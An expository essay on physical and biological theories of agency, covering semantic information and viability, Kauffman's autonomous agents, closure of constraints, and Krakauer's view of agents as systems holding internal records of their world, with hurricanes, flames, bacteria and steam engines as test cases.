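One bit of memory therefore adds about 4.5 bits of viability. That figure depends on how many dead states we distinguish. Using about a million instead of 1,024 raises it to 8.5 bits without changing the bird's chances of survival. This makes it risky to compare the scores of very different systems.

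### Meaningful and meaningless bits

The value of information measures how much the correlations matter in total, but doesn't identify which ones matter. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that has one bit of information about where its food is and 1,000 bits about things that make no difference to it. To separate the useful bit from the rest, they scramble the correlations only partly, by merging states of the environment so that the system can no longer tell them apart. They find the highest viability the system can reach for each amount of mutual information left intact. The information/viability curve plots this maximum viability against the amount of information.

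The amount of semantic information is the least mutual information the system needs to keep its actual viability, here 1 bit. Semantic efficiency is that amount divided by the total mutual information, here 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. The bird with two caches has an efficiency of 100 per cent.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example is a simulated agent in the middle of a row of five places. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent starts with full information about the food's location, which is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It moves toward the food, eats once the food is at most one place away, and dies if it goes five steps without eating. The agent can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle places, so it doesn't need to distinguish among them. Merging those three places leaves 1.37 bits of semantic information and an efficiency of about 0.6. Death adds 100 bits of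 entropy in this model, and the value of information is 22.1 bits.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also tried an agent that moves away from the food. Its value of information is −13.7 bits, but its amount of semantic information is again 1.37 bits, because the amount includes every bit that affects viability, whether it helps or harms. They welcome negative values because these allow a system to be mistaken about the world. They leave open whether the amount, the value or some other measure should identify agents. If it is the amount, a system that uses its information to avoid food is as much an agent as one that uses it to find food.

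*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) shows more clearly that the amount of information alone is not enough. LuValle and colleagues simulated two controllers that receive a random 0 or 1 and must produce a matching output. Both have a sensor that errs 10 per cent of the time, an internal channel that errs 5 per cent and an actuator that errs 10 per cent. One controller passes its reading on and the other inverts it. The same number of bits passes through each part of both controllers, yet over 100,000 trials the first succeeded 78.8 per cent of the time and the second 21.2 per cent. They also prove that information is necessary for a task like this. A controller that succeeds 78.8 per cent of the time must carry at least 0.25 bits through every link in its chain.

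Everything so far concerns *stored* semantic information, which the system already has at the start. A bird living through the winter on its memories of autumn relies on stored information. A bacterium that keeps sampling the sugar around it relies on *observed* semantic information, which it acquires as it goes. To measure this, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use transfer entropy,

I(Xₜ₊₁; Yₜ | Xₜ),

where X is the system and Y the environment. Transfer entropy is how much the environment's present state tells you about the system's next state, beyond what the system's present state already tells you. The test now leaves the starting situation alone and scrambles this influence at every step, without changing how the system affects the environment. If a system normally detects which of two places holds food, scrambling makes it "detect" one or the other at random, and it finds the food only half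 the time.

### What a bit costs and what it earns

Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare the work needed to establish a correlation with the benefit it brings. By Landauer's principle, lowering a system's entropy by one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J at 300 K. Acquiring a bit of mutual information generally takes at least that much work. They imagine a hamburger with 10⁶ J of free energy in one of two places, and a system with time to visit only one. Without the one bit of information about where the hamburger is, the system misses it half the time and gets 5 × 10⁵ J less on average. That energy would be enough to lower the system's entropy by about 1.7 × 10²⁶ bits.

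They call the ratio of benefit to cost the thermodynamic multiplier:

κ = ΔV / I(X;Y).

A multiplier above 1 means that the information's benefit exceeds the minimum energy needed to acquire it. The five-place agent has a multiplier of about 9.5. The bird with two caches has a multiplier of 4.5, which is much smaller than the hamburger's only because the example allows so few ways of being dead. A measurement may actually use much more energy than the minimum, or the environment may supply that energy. The calculation also assumes that the system and environment exchange negligible energy merely by interacting, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert aren't sure that this is always justified.

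Kolchinsky and Wolpert sharpen their contrast between agents and passive structures by describing systems that stay out of equilibrium because one part measures another and acts on the result. They call these information-powered non-equilibrium states. In feedback cooling, for example, a device tracks a particle's motion and pushes against it. Passive structures such as Bénard cells stay out of equilibrium only because they touch something hot on one side and cold on the other. The distinction is useful, but many machines and organisms fit both descriptions. A bird uses its memory to find food, and the chemical energy in the food keeps it out of equilibrium.

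### Hurricanes over land

Whether a hurricane counts as an agent depends heavily on which environments are in the ensemble. If they are all warm seas under cool air, a hurricane has fuel wherever we put it, so it scores low. A bird would score just as low in a forest where every food cache was full.

Suppose instead that the ensemble contains land as well as sea, and that the system is the air over a patch of the Earth's surface. Half the patches are warm sea with a hurricane above, and half are land with ordinary weather. A hurricane counts as one state and ordinary weather as any of 1,024, and τ is two days. Assume that hurricanes last that long over warm sea but break up over land, and that ordinary weather does not turn into a hurricane within that time. Without scrambling, half the patches still have a hurricane after two days, and the entropy is 6 bits. Scrambling moves half the hurricanes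 onto land, so only a quarter of the patches end up with one, and the entropy is 8.3 bits. The value of information is 2.3 bits, about half the bird's.

The observed version of the test gives the same answer for an ensemble of only hurricanes, which might be a better choice of system than a patch of air. In the theory's terms, a hurricane "observes" the sea by taking heat from it. Suppose half the hurricanes at a coast move inland and half stay at sea, and one day over land destroys a hurricane. After two days, half are left. Under scrambling, each hurricane responds each day as if the surface below were land or sea at random, so half break up on the first day and half of the rest on the second. That leaves a quarter, and the value of information is again 2.3 bits.

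The score depends on the timescale as much as on the place. A hurricane hardly weakens in an hour over land, and no hurricane lasts a year anywhere, so its score is high only for timescales of days. Kolchinsky and Wolpert tested the hurricane over an hour and the bird over a year. Over an hour, a bird with a scrambled memory would go hungry but survive.

The theory works better for Bénard cells. If you scramble which pans of oil are on the heat, convection stops in the pans that are now cold and starts in the ones that are now hot. Once the new cells have had time to form, as many pans have them as before, so scrambling doesn't reduce viability, whatever the ensemble. This gives a precise meaning to Kolchinsky and Wolpert's remark that passive structures appear whenever the conditions are right. Hurricanes are harder to exclude because a new one doesn't form over a warm sea within days of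 the old one being lost. Candle flames are also harder to exclude, because an unlit wick doesn't relight itself.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert anticipate part of the objection. They stress that every score depends on the chosen system, timescale and ensemble, and that these choices should suit the system's dynamics. For humans, they recommend timescales over which information has some effect on survival, from about 100 milliseconds to 100 years. This advice is sensible for a biologist who already knows that the subject is an agent. But applying the same rule to hurricanes means choosing a timescale of days and an ensemble that includes coasts, and hurricanes score well under those choices.

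They also propose a more objective method, which is to choose the system, timescale and ensemble that maximise semantic information or its value. This would treat every candidate equally, and it might find agents nobody had thought to look for. However, it doesn't support the verdict on hurricanes, because an ensemble with only warm seas scores zero and maximising would never select it. In the patch example, the best ensemble has hurricanes in about 58 per cent of cases and scores 2.4 bits. A real hurricane also contains far more matter than a bird, so a full count of molecular arrangements might well put the hurricane ahead.

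Maximising over systems also risks giving the highest score to an odd collection of parts that nobody would call a thing. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) guards against this in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by fixed rules. It counts a region as the later stage of an individual only if a short program can find that region from what is known about the earlier stage. This excludes regions assembled cell by cell from wherever the information happens to be. LuValle and colleagues suggest checking whether results hold across all plausible boundaries. In one of their automata, widening the "agent" from six cells to twenty reversed which side had more influence on the other, though the change also altered which cells followed which rule.

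A more promising repair, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave for future work, is to allow only interventions that scramble information without adding or removing much energy. Rewriting a bird's memory barely changes the energy of the bird or the forest, and the bird starves later because of where it flies, whereas moving a hurricane onto land directly cuts off its heat. But this repair seems to require identifying which part of the system holds the information, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert count it as an advantage of their theory that it does not require separating sensors from the rest of the body.

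### Foragers, daisies and synthetic cells

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the theory to a simulated forager. The forager moves at constant speed across a square field, burning fuel, and dies when the fuel runs out. When it senses a food item, which it can do from up to four units away, it turns toward the item and keeps going until it is within one unit and can eat it. Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the forager's information by adding random errors to the direction it turned. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels and used the average lifetime as the measure of viability.

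Small errors made almost no difference, but beyond a certain point lifetimes fell sharply. The geometry explains why. As the forager moves, it sweeps up everything within one unit on either side of its path. It will therefore reach an item four units away as long as its heading is off by no more than about 14.5 degrees, the angle whose sine is 1/4. The information needed for that accuracy is

log₂(π / arcsin(1/4)) ≈ 3.6 bits

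per detection, and greater precision is mostly wasted. The threshold was the same at six speeds and for four styles of search, including a random walk. This is good evidence that the method can separate useful bits from useless ones, at least where a designer has built both into the model.

The forager's score still depends on its surroundings. In a sufficiently rich field, even a forager with a completely random sensor lives practically forever, so a working sensor would have no survival value. By the theory's standard, a forager moved to such a field would stop being an agent, although nothing inside it had changed. Sowinski and colleagues note that hurricanes and cells are both driven systems far from equilibrium, but only cells count as agents. They leave it to later work to explore whether semantic information explains the difference.

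The scrambling test is hard to run on larger models. In *Exo-Daisy World*, Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024) studied an imaginary planet where black daisies absorb sunlight and white daisies reflect it, and together they keep the temperature within a range that suits both. The model has four variables: the two daisy populations, the temperature and the star's brightness. These can be divided into agent and environment in 14 ways. Sowinski and colleagues chose the daisies as the agent and measured viability as the share of habitable land they cover. They found that correlations between the daisies and the planet grew stronger as the star brightened. They did not run the scrambling test, because trying every possible intervention would take too much computation, so their results don't show how much of the correlation the daisies need.

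Other researchers have studied synthetic cells, artificial compartments that carry out some of a living cell's functions. Ruzzante, Del Moro and Magarini (2023), in *Synthetic Cells Extract Semantic Information From Their Environment*, simulated such cells near a tumour, where a signal molecule from the cancer cells triggers them to make a toxic drug. Del Moro and Magarini (2024), in *Semantic Information as a Measure of Synthetic Cells’ Knowledge of the Environment*, then measured observed semantic information in the same scenario. They defined it as the least perception of the environment that the synthetic cells need to work as well as they would with full perception. This measure substitutes the cells' functioning for their existence, which is a large change because making the drug helps the patient and need not help the synthetic cell to last. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation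 via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) notes that the result depends strictly on when one measures viability.

Bartlett and colleagues make the broadest claim for the theory, arguing that using semantic information is one of the most distinctive features of living and nearly living systems, and that hurricanes may in principle persist without it. The point about hurricanes is true of those that never leave warm water. In one experiment they propose, molecules that copy themselves would grow in a flow reactor under alternating weak and strong light, each of which favours different molecules. If the population retains some memory of past conditions, it should produce more copies when those conditions help to predict the next ones. In another, electrodes would drive a chemical garden, a mineral structure that grows in solution, with increasingly complex voltage patterns, and the researchers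 would look for matching complexity inside the garden. A match alone would not be enough, since a rock's temperature also follows the weather. Bartlett and colleagues also require that processing the information improve the system's viability.

The information that an *E. coli* cell receives limits how fast it can climb a chemical gradient. Kamino (2026), in *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*, reports that the cells encode about 100 times less information than the random arrival of molecules at their receptors would allow. To calculate semantic information from such measurements, an experimenter would also have to find out how much a slower climb reduces a cell's chance of survival.

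## Agency as a system's maintenance of itself

A steam engine that runs out of coal goes cold, but its owner can light it again. A bacterium that starves for long enough can't be restarted, because the membrane and enzymes needed to restart it have decayed. Several biologists and philosophers hold that this difference is what matters for agency. On their view, the bacterium has a stake in its own functioning and the engine doesn't, even if a governor keeps the engine running steadily. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also tie agency to staying in existence, but their theory disregards how a system does so.

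### Kauffman's definition

In *Molecular autonomous agents*, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman (2003) asks what a physical system must be like to act on its own behalf, as a bacterium seems to when it swims toward sugar. He defines an autonomous agent as a system that can reproduce itself and that performs at least one thermodynamic work cycle. Because this is a definition, it can be useful or useless but not true or false.

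A work cycle does work and then returns to a state from which it can start again. In Carnot's ideal engine, hot compressed gas expands in a cylinder and pushes a piston out. The cylinder then touches something cold while someone pushes the piston back in. This takes less work than the gas did, because a gas that stays cool is easier to compress. Compressing the gas further, away from the cold, makes it hot again. The cycle thus links expansion, which happens by itself, to compression, which doesn't. Kauffman adds a handle to the usual drawing of the engine, because something has to move the cylinder between hot and cold at the right moments. In a real engine, gears and rods do this.

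In *Autonomous Agents*, a chapter of his book *Investigations* (2000), Kauffman gives steam engines as an example of systems that perform work cycles. He does not count them as autonomous agents, because they do not build other steam engines. He also excludes a chain of 32 amino acids, made by the chemist Reza Ghadiri, that copies itself by joining a fragment of 15 to a fragment of 17. The chain reproduces but does not perform a work cycle, because the reaction only runs toward equilibrium and nothing drives any part of it back.

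He then describes an imaginary chemical system that would do both. A short strand of DNA joins two half-length strands into a copy of itself. Breaking down an energy-rich molecule, pyrophosphate, pushes this copying further than it would go alone, and light energy rebuilds the pyrophosphate. One product of the breakdown speeds up the copying, while pyrophosphate slows its own rebuilding, so the two halves of the cycle tend to take turns. When Kauffman and four colleagues simulated the system, it copied its DNA faster than the strands did without the work cycle.

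If such a system ran backward, it would break its DNA copies into the half-length strands it makes them from and might give off light. Kauffman calls the result a flashlight. A Carnot engine run backward still works as a refrigerator, but the reversed chemical system no longer reproduces and so is no longer an agent. He also writes that "there is no agency at equilibrium", since the cycle stops without a supply of light and half-length strands.

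The definition gives the expected answer for bacteria and engines, but it doesn't explain why agency should require both reproduction and work cycles. An automated factory that built steam engines and more factories would seem to qualify as an agent. Kauffman might welcome that result, since he expected chemists to build artificial agents within decades. He explains the connection between reproduction and work cycles by looking more closely at what work is.

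### Work that rebuilds its own constraints

Steam released into the open air spreads in every direction. Inside a cylinder, it can expand in only one direction, so the disorderly motion of its molecules moves the piston. Kauffman adopts the chemist Peter Atkins's idea that work is energy released under such constraints. He then asks where the constraints come from. Making them usually takes work, such as casting the cylinder and fitting the piston, and that work usually requires constraints of its own.

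A cell spends energy to make lipids, which form a membrane that changes how easily molecules dissolved in it react. The cell also builds enzymes, each of which favours one of several possible reactions. The product of that reaction may open a channel in the membrane and let in ions that set off further work. This continues until the cell has built a rough copy of itself. On this account, reproduction and work cycles are linked because a cell's work makes the constraints that its later work needs.

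Kauffman complained that science had no theory of such organisation. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, supply definitions:

1. A *constraint* on a process is something that makes a difference to the process and that the process leaves unchanged, in the relevant respects, over the time the process takes. Blood vessels steer oxygen to the cells, and carrying one load of oxygen doesn't alter their shape.
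2. One constraint *depends* on another if the other acts on a process that produces or repairs it. An enzyme depends on the ribosomes that assemble it.
3. A set of constraints has *closure* if each member depends directly on another member, each helps to produce or repair another, and the set doesn't split into two separate closed sets.

The cylinder of a steam engine is a constraint by this definition, because a stroke of the piston leaves it unchanged. When it wears out after years of use, a foundry has to replace it. The engine's constraints come from outside, whereas a cell's enzymes help to make the ribosomes that make enzymes. Closure means that the constraints form a loop like this one. The cell still needs food, and energy and matter flow through it.

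A governor makes the contrast less obvious. An engine that races can burst its flywheel, so the governor helps the engine last by preventing racing. By Montévil and Mossio's definition, the engine still doesn't maintain itself, because the governor neither produces nor repairs the flywheel. Running from a predator protects an animal in a similar way, but the animal also rebuilds the muscles it runs with.

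The loop can also close outside the engine. Kauffman remarks that British steam pumps drained the mines that yielded the coal and iron for more steam pumps. If anything maintains itself in this case, it is an industry that includes the miners, the foundrymen and the engine. Montévil and Mossio would probably say that even the industry lacks closure. They consider a group in which some people hunt and others cook, and suggest that the cooks depend on the hunters only indirectly, because other processes come between the hunting and the maintenance of the cooks' bodies.

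### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from the ordinary meaning of "agent", which they summarise as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. They draw three conditions for agency from this.

*Individuality* means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because someone uses them as one. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a network of processes in which each depends on at least one of the others, supports at least one of the others, and would run down if cut off from the network. The reactions of a cell mostly stop when the cell is broken open, whereas a cylinder taken out of an engine remains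 a cylinder for decades.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the active side in its interaction with the environment. A system can be the active side without supplying the energy, although Kauffman's emphasis on work suggests otherwise. The wind carries a gliding bird, for example, but gliding is still something the bird does. Statistical measures of influence don't establish which side is active either. For most of the way down, a person diving off a cliff moves much like a person who has fallen off it, because gravity and air determine both paths.

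Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent changes the conditions under which it and the environment affect each other. In their notation,

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E), dE/dt = G_Q(S, E), Δp = H_T(S).

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions on their interaction, such as whether the diver's feet are on rock. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. According to the third, the agent's own state changes one or more of the conditions in Q, labeled p, during some interval T. The diver's legs do this at the moment of the jump, and gravity causes the fall that follows. The bird changes its conditions by tilting a wing.

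This separates action from energy supply, but it does little to exclude a governor, which adjusts a valve while the steam provides the force. Barandiaran and colleagues also concede that their description of asymmetry is incomplete. Excluding engines depends mostly on the other two conditions.

*Normativity* means that the system's activity can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. Unlike a planet, which can't fail to follow the law of gravity, a bacterium can fail to find food. The standard comes from the bacterium because its reactions continue only within certain limits. The table gives five of Barandiaran and colleagues' verdicts and adds one on the governed engine, based on the same reasoning.

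| Case | Marks itself off | Active side | Own norm served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steam engine with a governor | No | Only loosely | No, the mill owner's |

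Only the bacterium meets all three conditions. A tremor isn't one of a person's actions, though the person is an agent in other respects. Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition of an agent is a self-sustaining network of processes that adjusts its exchanges with the environment in ways that help sustain the network. The definition doesn't mention reproduction. It doesn't mention metabolism either, because they allow that networks of habits or of brain activity might sustain themselves in a comparable way.

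The step from self-maintenance to norms is open to challenge. A bacterium will die unless it finds food, but that alone doesn't show that it *ought* to find food. Kauffman admits that his definition jumps this gap, and he suspects he has found only the minimum physical conditions under which it becomes natural to talk of acting and valuing. That more modest claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't rule out someone finding it natural to talk about a candle in the same way.

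### Flames, hurricanes and mules

A candle flame keeps itself hot enough to burn. It vaporises wax for fuel and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries off waste gases. *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2014) quotes this description from the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who concludes that the flame maintains itself. Similarly, a hurricane's rising air draws in moist air from over the sea, and the moisture condenses and releases heat that keeps the air rising.

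Mossio and Bich report that the literature hasn't settled whether such structures contribute to their own existence. Those who deny it say outside conditions are enough to determine what the structure does, so self-maintenance is only an observer's way of describing it. That is plausible for Bénard cells but much less so for a flame. An unlit candle stays unlit in the same air in which a lit one burns, and the difference is the heat that the flame itself maintains.

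Mossio and Bich also argue that if flames and hurricanes do maintain themselves, we should accept that they are directed toward an end, but only minimally. Such a structure produces one large-scale constraint, its own overall pattern, and is simple enough to arise spontaneously. An organism has many constraints that maintain one another, which is called closure, and each has a function because it contributes something different. A flame has no closure, and its parts have no functions. The same reasoning excludes the water cycle, because water would go on evaporating and raining down even if rivers didn't carve their beds.

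On a closer look, a candle flame seems to involve more than one constraint. The air drawn up by the flame cools the outside of the candle and so preserves a rim of solid wax, which holds the pool of melted wax that feeds the flame. The rim constrains the melted wax, and the air current helps to make the rim. The current also depends on the rim, but only indirectly, because the wax has to climb the wick and burn before it heats any air. Montévil and Mossio's requirement of *direct* dependence therefore probably excludes the candle. But they say they offer no theoretical justification for it, beyond suggesting that looser dependence wouldn't allow the close coordination found in organisms.

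Barandiaran and colleagues can exclude flames for a different reason. Their definition, read literally, might admit a flame, since the current a flame sets up changes its oxygen supply and helps keep it burning. But they add that an agent compensates when something threatens to push it outside its limits. A flame does nothing different when it runs short of wax, and a hurricane over cooling water doesn't turn back toward warmer water, but a bacterium that stops meeting more sugar changes direction more often. This is a better reason to exclude flames than a count of their constraints, but it depends on information, because a system can compensate only if some part of it registers how things are going. Self-maintenance alone therefore doesn't separate bacteria from flames.

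The mule, by contrast, is a problem only for definitions that require reproduction. In his online talk *The Adjacent Possible*, Kauffman (2003) says that his definition fits all free-living cells "excepting weird special cases". A mule's cells divide and perform work cycles, but the mule as a whole leaves no offspring, and it would be strange to deny that it acts when it walks to a trough. Montévil and Mossio's closure and the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues both cover the mule, because it digests, heals and looks for food. Mossio and Bich give a more general reason for putting the individual first, which is that accounts that derive an organism's ends from natural selection locate those ends in a lineage, and a lineage exists only if individuals can already keep themselves alive.

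Dropping reproduction, however, makes the Pacific salmon harder to classify as an agent. A salmon that swims upriver to spawn uses up its body and dies, so its most strenuous action works against its own maintenance. Kauffman's definition fits the salmon more easily than the mule, because the salmon reproduces. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that an agent's norms need not all concern bodily survival, and that the salmon's patterns of brain activity or behaviour may sustain themselves, but someone would have to show that they do.

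### Matters of degree

Montévil and Mossio treat closure as a yes-or-no property. They admit that nobody has a complete list of the constraints in any organism, and recommend applying "closure" to the largest closed set in the best available description. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They want to show that an organism as a whole, and not just its parts or surroundings, can cause things, and they propose eight criteria on which systems can vary.

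One criterion for agency is thermodynamic autonomy. The system must stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings behind a physical boundary, which also shields it from much of what happens outside. A cell membrane is such a boundary, and its receptors can signal that a chemical is present without letting it in. Another criterion is persistence, and a third is activity that starts from within. In the human brain, for instance, task-specific activity is typically only 1–2 per cent of the background activity in the same area. The remaining criteria concern how tightly the parts are integrated, whether low-level physics leaves outcomes open, whether different low-level states can amount to the same high-level one, how far the system's past shapes its behaviour, and whether it has norms of its own.

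A steam engine does fairly well on thermodynamic autonomy because its boiler wall keeps hot steam apart from cool air, whereas a flame has no such wall. The flame does better on persistence. Potter and Mitchell say that a rock lasts because it is hard and inert, while an organism lasts as a pattern whose atoms are continually replaced. The engine lasts mostly as a rock does, and the flame lasts as a pattern. Scoring the criteria separately shows this difference, which a single verdict on each system would hide, but Potter and Mitchell don't say how to combine the scores.

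The philosopher Kathryn Nave, whose book *A Drive to Survive* criticises the free energy principle (a mathematical theory of how living things persist), emphasises this kind of persistence most. She argues that the structures that channel an organism's flows of energy look stable but depend on those same flows. In an interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* (2026), she says that a machine can be built one part at a time because each finished part stays unchanged until the next is added. The parts of an organism need one another from the start, so she thinks it almost impossible to build one except by starting from a protocell and waiting billions of years, though Kauffman was far more optimistic.

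Flames and organisms share something that engines lack, but Nave's contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Bacterial spores survive for years with almost no metabolism, and laboratories freeze embryos and thaw them later. During that time their structures last without the flows, much as a cold engine does. Spores still decay slowly, and only a revived cell can repair the damage. But defending the contrast this way bases it on what repairs the parts, as Montévil and Mossio do, rather than on whether the parts are stable. Freezing also weakens the argument about construction, since parts that last when frozen might be stored until the others are ready.

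*Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) proposes that agency depends on a two-part loop inside a self-maintaining system. In internal coarse-graining, the system itself, rather than a scientist, reduces its many microscopic states to a few large-scale variables. In downward causation, those variables then limit what the microscopic parts do. Agency also requires that the system generate its own constraints rather than receive them from a designer. A rolling stone has neither part of the loop. Large language models have both, but Horibe and Suzuki exclude them because people set their training objectives. A bacterium has minimal agency and humans have the most.

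They say that Watt's governor has downward causation, because the angle of its arms controls the valve, but no internal coarse-graining, because its parts are directly coupled. The second claim is doubtful. The angle reduces the motion of a large machine to a single number, whether or not anyone observes it. Enzymes and receptors also work by direct physical coupling. If the governor does coarse-grain, only the origin of its constraints excludes it from being an agent.

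Horibe and Suzuki's main evidence that bacteria generate their own constraints has a similar weakness. *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because in its usual surroundings warmth comes before a loss of oxygen. When experimenters reversed that pattern, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. But evolution made that change over generations, much as an engineer might refit a governor. Unlike an engine, though, a single cell itself keeps making the parts that carry out the response.

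## Agency as an internal record of the world

A bacterium can compensate for a shortage of sugar only because something inside it varies with the sugar outside. David Krakauer, an evolutionary biologist who heads the Santa Fe Institute, treats such internal records as the defining feature of his field, complexity science. In 2023 he told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *David Krakauer on Complexity, Agency, and Information*, that the field studies "teleonomic matter", or matter with purpose. He said that all such matter encodes the world it lives in, whether in a microbe's genome, a brain's neurons or a computer. He doesn't count hurricanes and vortices as complex systems, even though they organise themselves, and he also excludes the Milky Way.

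Krakauer told Paul Middlebrooks (2025), in *David Krakauer reflects on the foundations and future of complexity science*, that complexity science studies machines of every kind, built or evolved. He uses "machine" to mean roughly any mechanism that runs on a supply of energy and does adaptive work. He also distinguishes information from purpose. Physicists can calculate the information in a black hole, so a theory of information covers much more than purposeful matter. Encoding the world must therefore involve more than correlating with it.

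### A ball and a map

Krakauer says that if you open up an adaptive system, you find a memory from which you can read where the system is in its surroundings. A ball rolling down a hill has no such map, which is his answer to the people who, he complains, keep asking why the ball isn't adapting to the hill. Their question resembles one raised on LessWrong about whether physics is an agent, since physicists can derive the ball's path by minimising its action.

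Krakauer blames much of the confusion on a picture biologists borrowed from physics, in which natural selection moves a population uphill on a landscape whose height represents fitness. He would keep the landscape but replace the ball moving across it with a map that improves as the organism explores. Suppose food lies in one of eight valleys, and each trip lets an animal rule out half the remaining valleys. After three trips, the animal has gained 3 bits and knows where to go, whereas a ball released three times from the same spot rolls the same way each time.

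A real ball picks up dents, which record the rocks it has hit and may alter how it rolls next time. But nothing makes those changes improve its path. Krakauer's account therefore also needs a lasting record and some process that makes the record more accurate.

### Why transient patterns make poor memories

Krakauer credits the point about lasting records to the physicist Philip Anderson. Swirls of cream in coffee are bad at storing information because the fluid and the cup determine their shapes, and they soon vanish. To keep the information it captures from its surroundings, a system needs something closer to an equilibrium structure, which persists without a constant flow of energy.

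Such a structure must also have several possible states. Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, starts with the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogens at the base. The laws of physics favour neither the upright pyramid nor the inverted one, and the molecule turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, so its orientation could store a bit for less than a billionth of a second. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms also has a mirror image that the laws treat equally, but it never flips. Its handedness depends on its history, which physicists call a broken symmetry.

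The laws of physics barely constrain the order of DNA's four bases, so a strand of 100 bases can hold up to 200 bits of information about the history that produced it. Anderson called this property "information-bearing crystallinity" and thought it essential to life.

Anderson and Stein (1981) later made the case against transient patterns in *Broken Symmetry, Emergent Properties, Dissipative Structures, Life*. They observed that convection cells and vortices seem unstable and short-lived, and that a laser keeps to one pattern of light only if its mirrors are in the right places. They did not believe that anyone could demonstrate a stable dissipative structure in any inanimate system. That is too strong, because astronomers have watched Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a giant storm, since the nineteenth century. But a storm that lasts for centuries may store little information if it has only one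 pattern to settle into.

Krakauer (2023), in *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity*, finds the requirement of both stability and diversity in a 1983 paper of Anderson's. Anderson's model was the spin glass, a material whose atoms act as tiny magnets, or spins, that point up (+1) or down (−1). Its energy is

H = −Σ Jᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ,

where Sᵢ is the direction of one spin, and the random number Jᵢⱼ determines whether two spins have less energy when they agree or when they disagree. If three spins all "prefer" to disagree, at least one pair must be disappointed, and six of the eight possible arrangements tie for the lowest energy. If all three prefer to agree, only two arrangements tie. In a large spin glass, the number of long-lived arrangements grows exponentially with size, and the material moves between them very slowly. The physicist John Hopfield used the same mathematics to model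 memory.

This is a good reason to deny that convection cells have much memory, but a weaker reason to deny that driven processes matter to memory. DNA lasts as long as it does partly because enzymes use energy to keep repairing it. Stability also isn't enough for agency. A lunar crater is an excellent record of an impact, but the Moon doesn't use that record. When Carroll asked whether a system could carry a model of the world without having a goal, Krakauer allowed that it could hold "a simple archive" but seemed to doubt that this would make it purposeful.

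### How natural selection corrects the record

Even a stable record picks up errors when it is copied. Suppose each bit of a genome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flipped by copying in each generation. After 1,000 generations without correction, a bit in the descendant carries only about 0.013 bits of information about the same bit in its ancestor. Krakauer concludes that something must "inspect" every bit that lasts.

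He calls natural selection a demon, after Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. This demon has many parts, since a tree, an ant or the amount of water nearby can each affect whether a creature with a particular gene survives. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* uses the same comparison, treating each mutation as a measurement of the environment and selection as a filter that keeps only the measurements that help the organism survive.

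Stored information tends to disappear once it stops mattering. *Origins of Life* (2017) describes a virus's RNA that shrank from 4,500 bases to 218 as it evolved in the laboratory under competition to replicate. Its storage capacity therefore fell from 9,000 bits to 436.

*Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization* (Krakauer, 2011) states as a general limit that organisms cannot be more complex than the environment that selects them. If a genome contains 100 unrelated bits, its environment must supply 100 bits of correction. A genome that repeats one ten-bit pattern ten times needs much less. Carroll objected that the idea of natural selection would fit in a haiku, and Krakauer replied that he meant everything in the environment that acts on the genome.

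Selection gives the map a standard of accuracy that the dented ball lacks. A useful bit of information lasts because creatures without it did worse. Krakauer's view is therefore close to Kolchinsky and Wolpert's semantic information, except that his standard is past survival over generations.

### From a gradient to a trip to the shop

A bacterium that climbs a sugar gradient gets continual guidance, because the concentration rises as the cell approaches the source. Krakauer contrasts this with going to a shop for orange juice. No signal in the street gets steadily stronger as you approach the shop, so you need a stored map and a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation on the way. Carroll adds that the destination matters more than the route, since he may either walk or drive to the shop.

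Krakauer describes this as a step from simple adaptation to agency. If we read him strictly, the bacterium is adaptive matter but not yet an agent, even though its genome encodes its world. A delivery robot with a street map would more easily qualify as an agent. Krakauer was speaking in conversation and may not have intended so sharp a line. He says that nobody has a theory of how the step occurs, only models that could accumulate enough bits to encode a path.

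Carroll thinks the earlier steps belong to the same science. He told Krakauer that galaxies, hurricanes and their relation to the second law should count as complexity too, perhaps as a separate branch. In a later solo episode of his podcast, he argues that matter with goals probably develops in stages rather than arising from random molecules in one step, and that the earliest stages need not process information.

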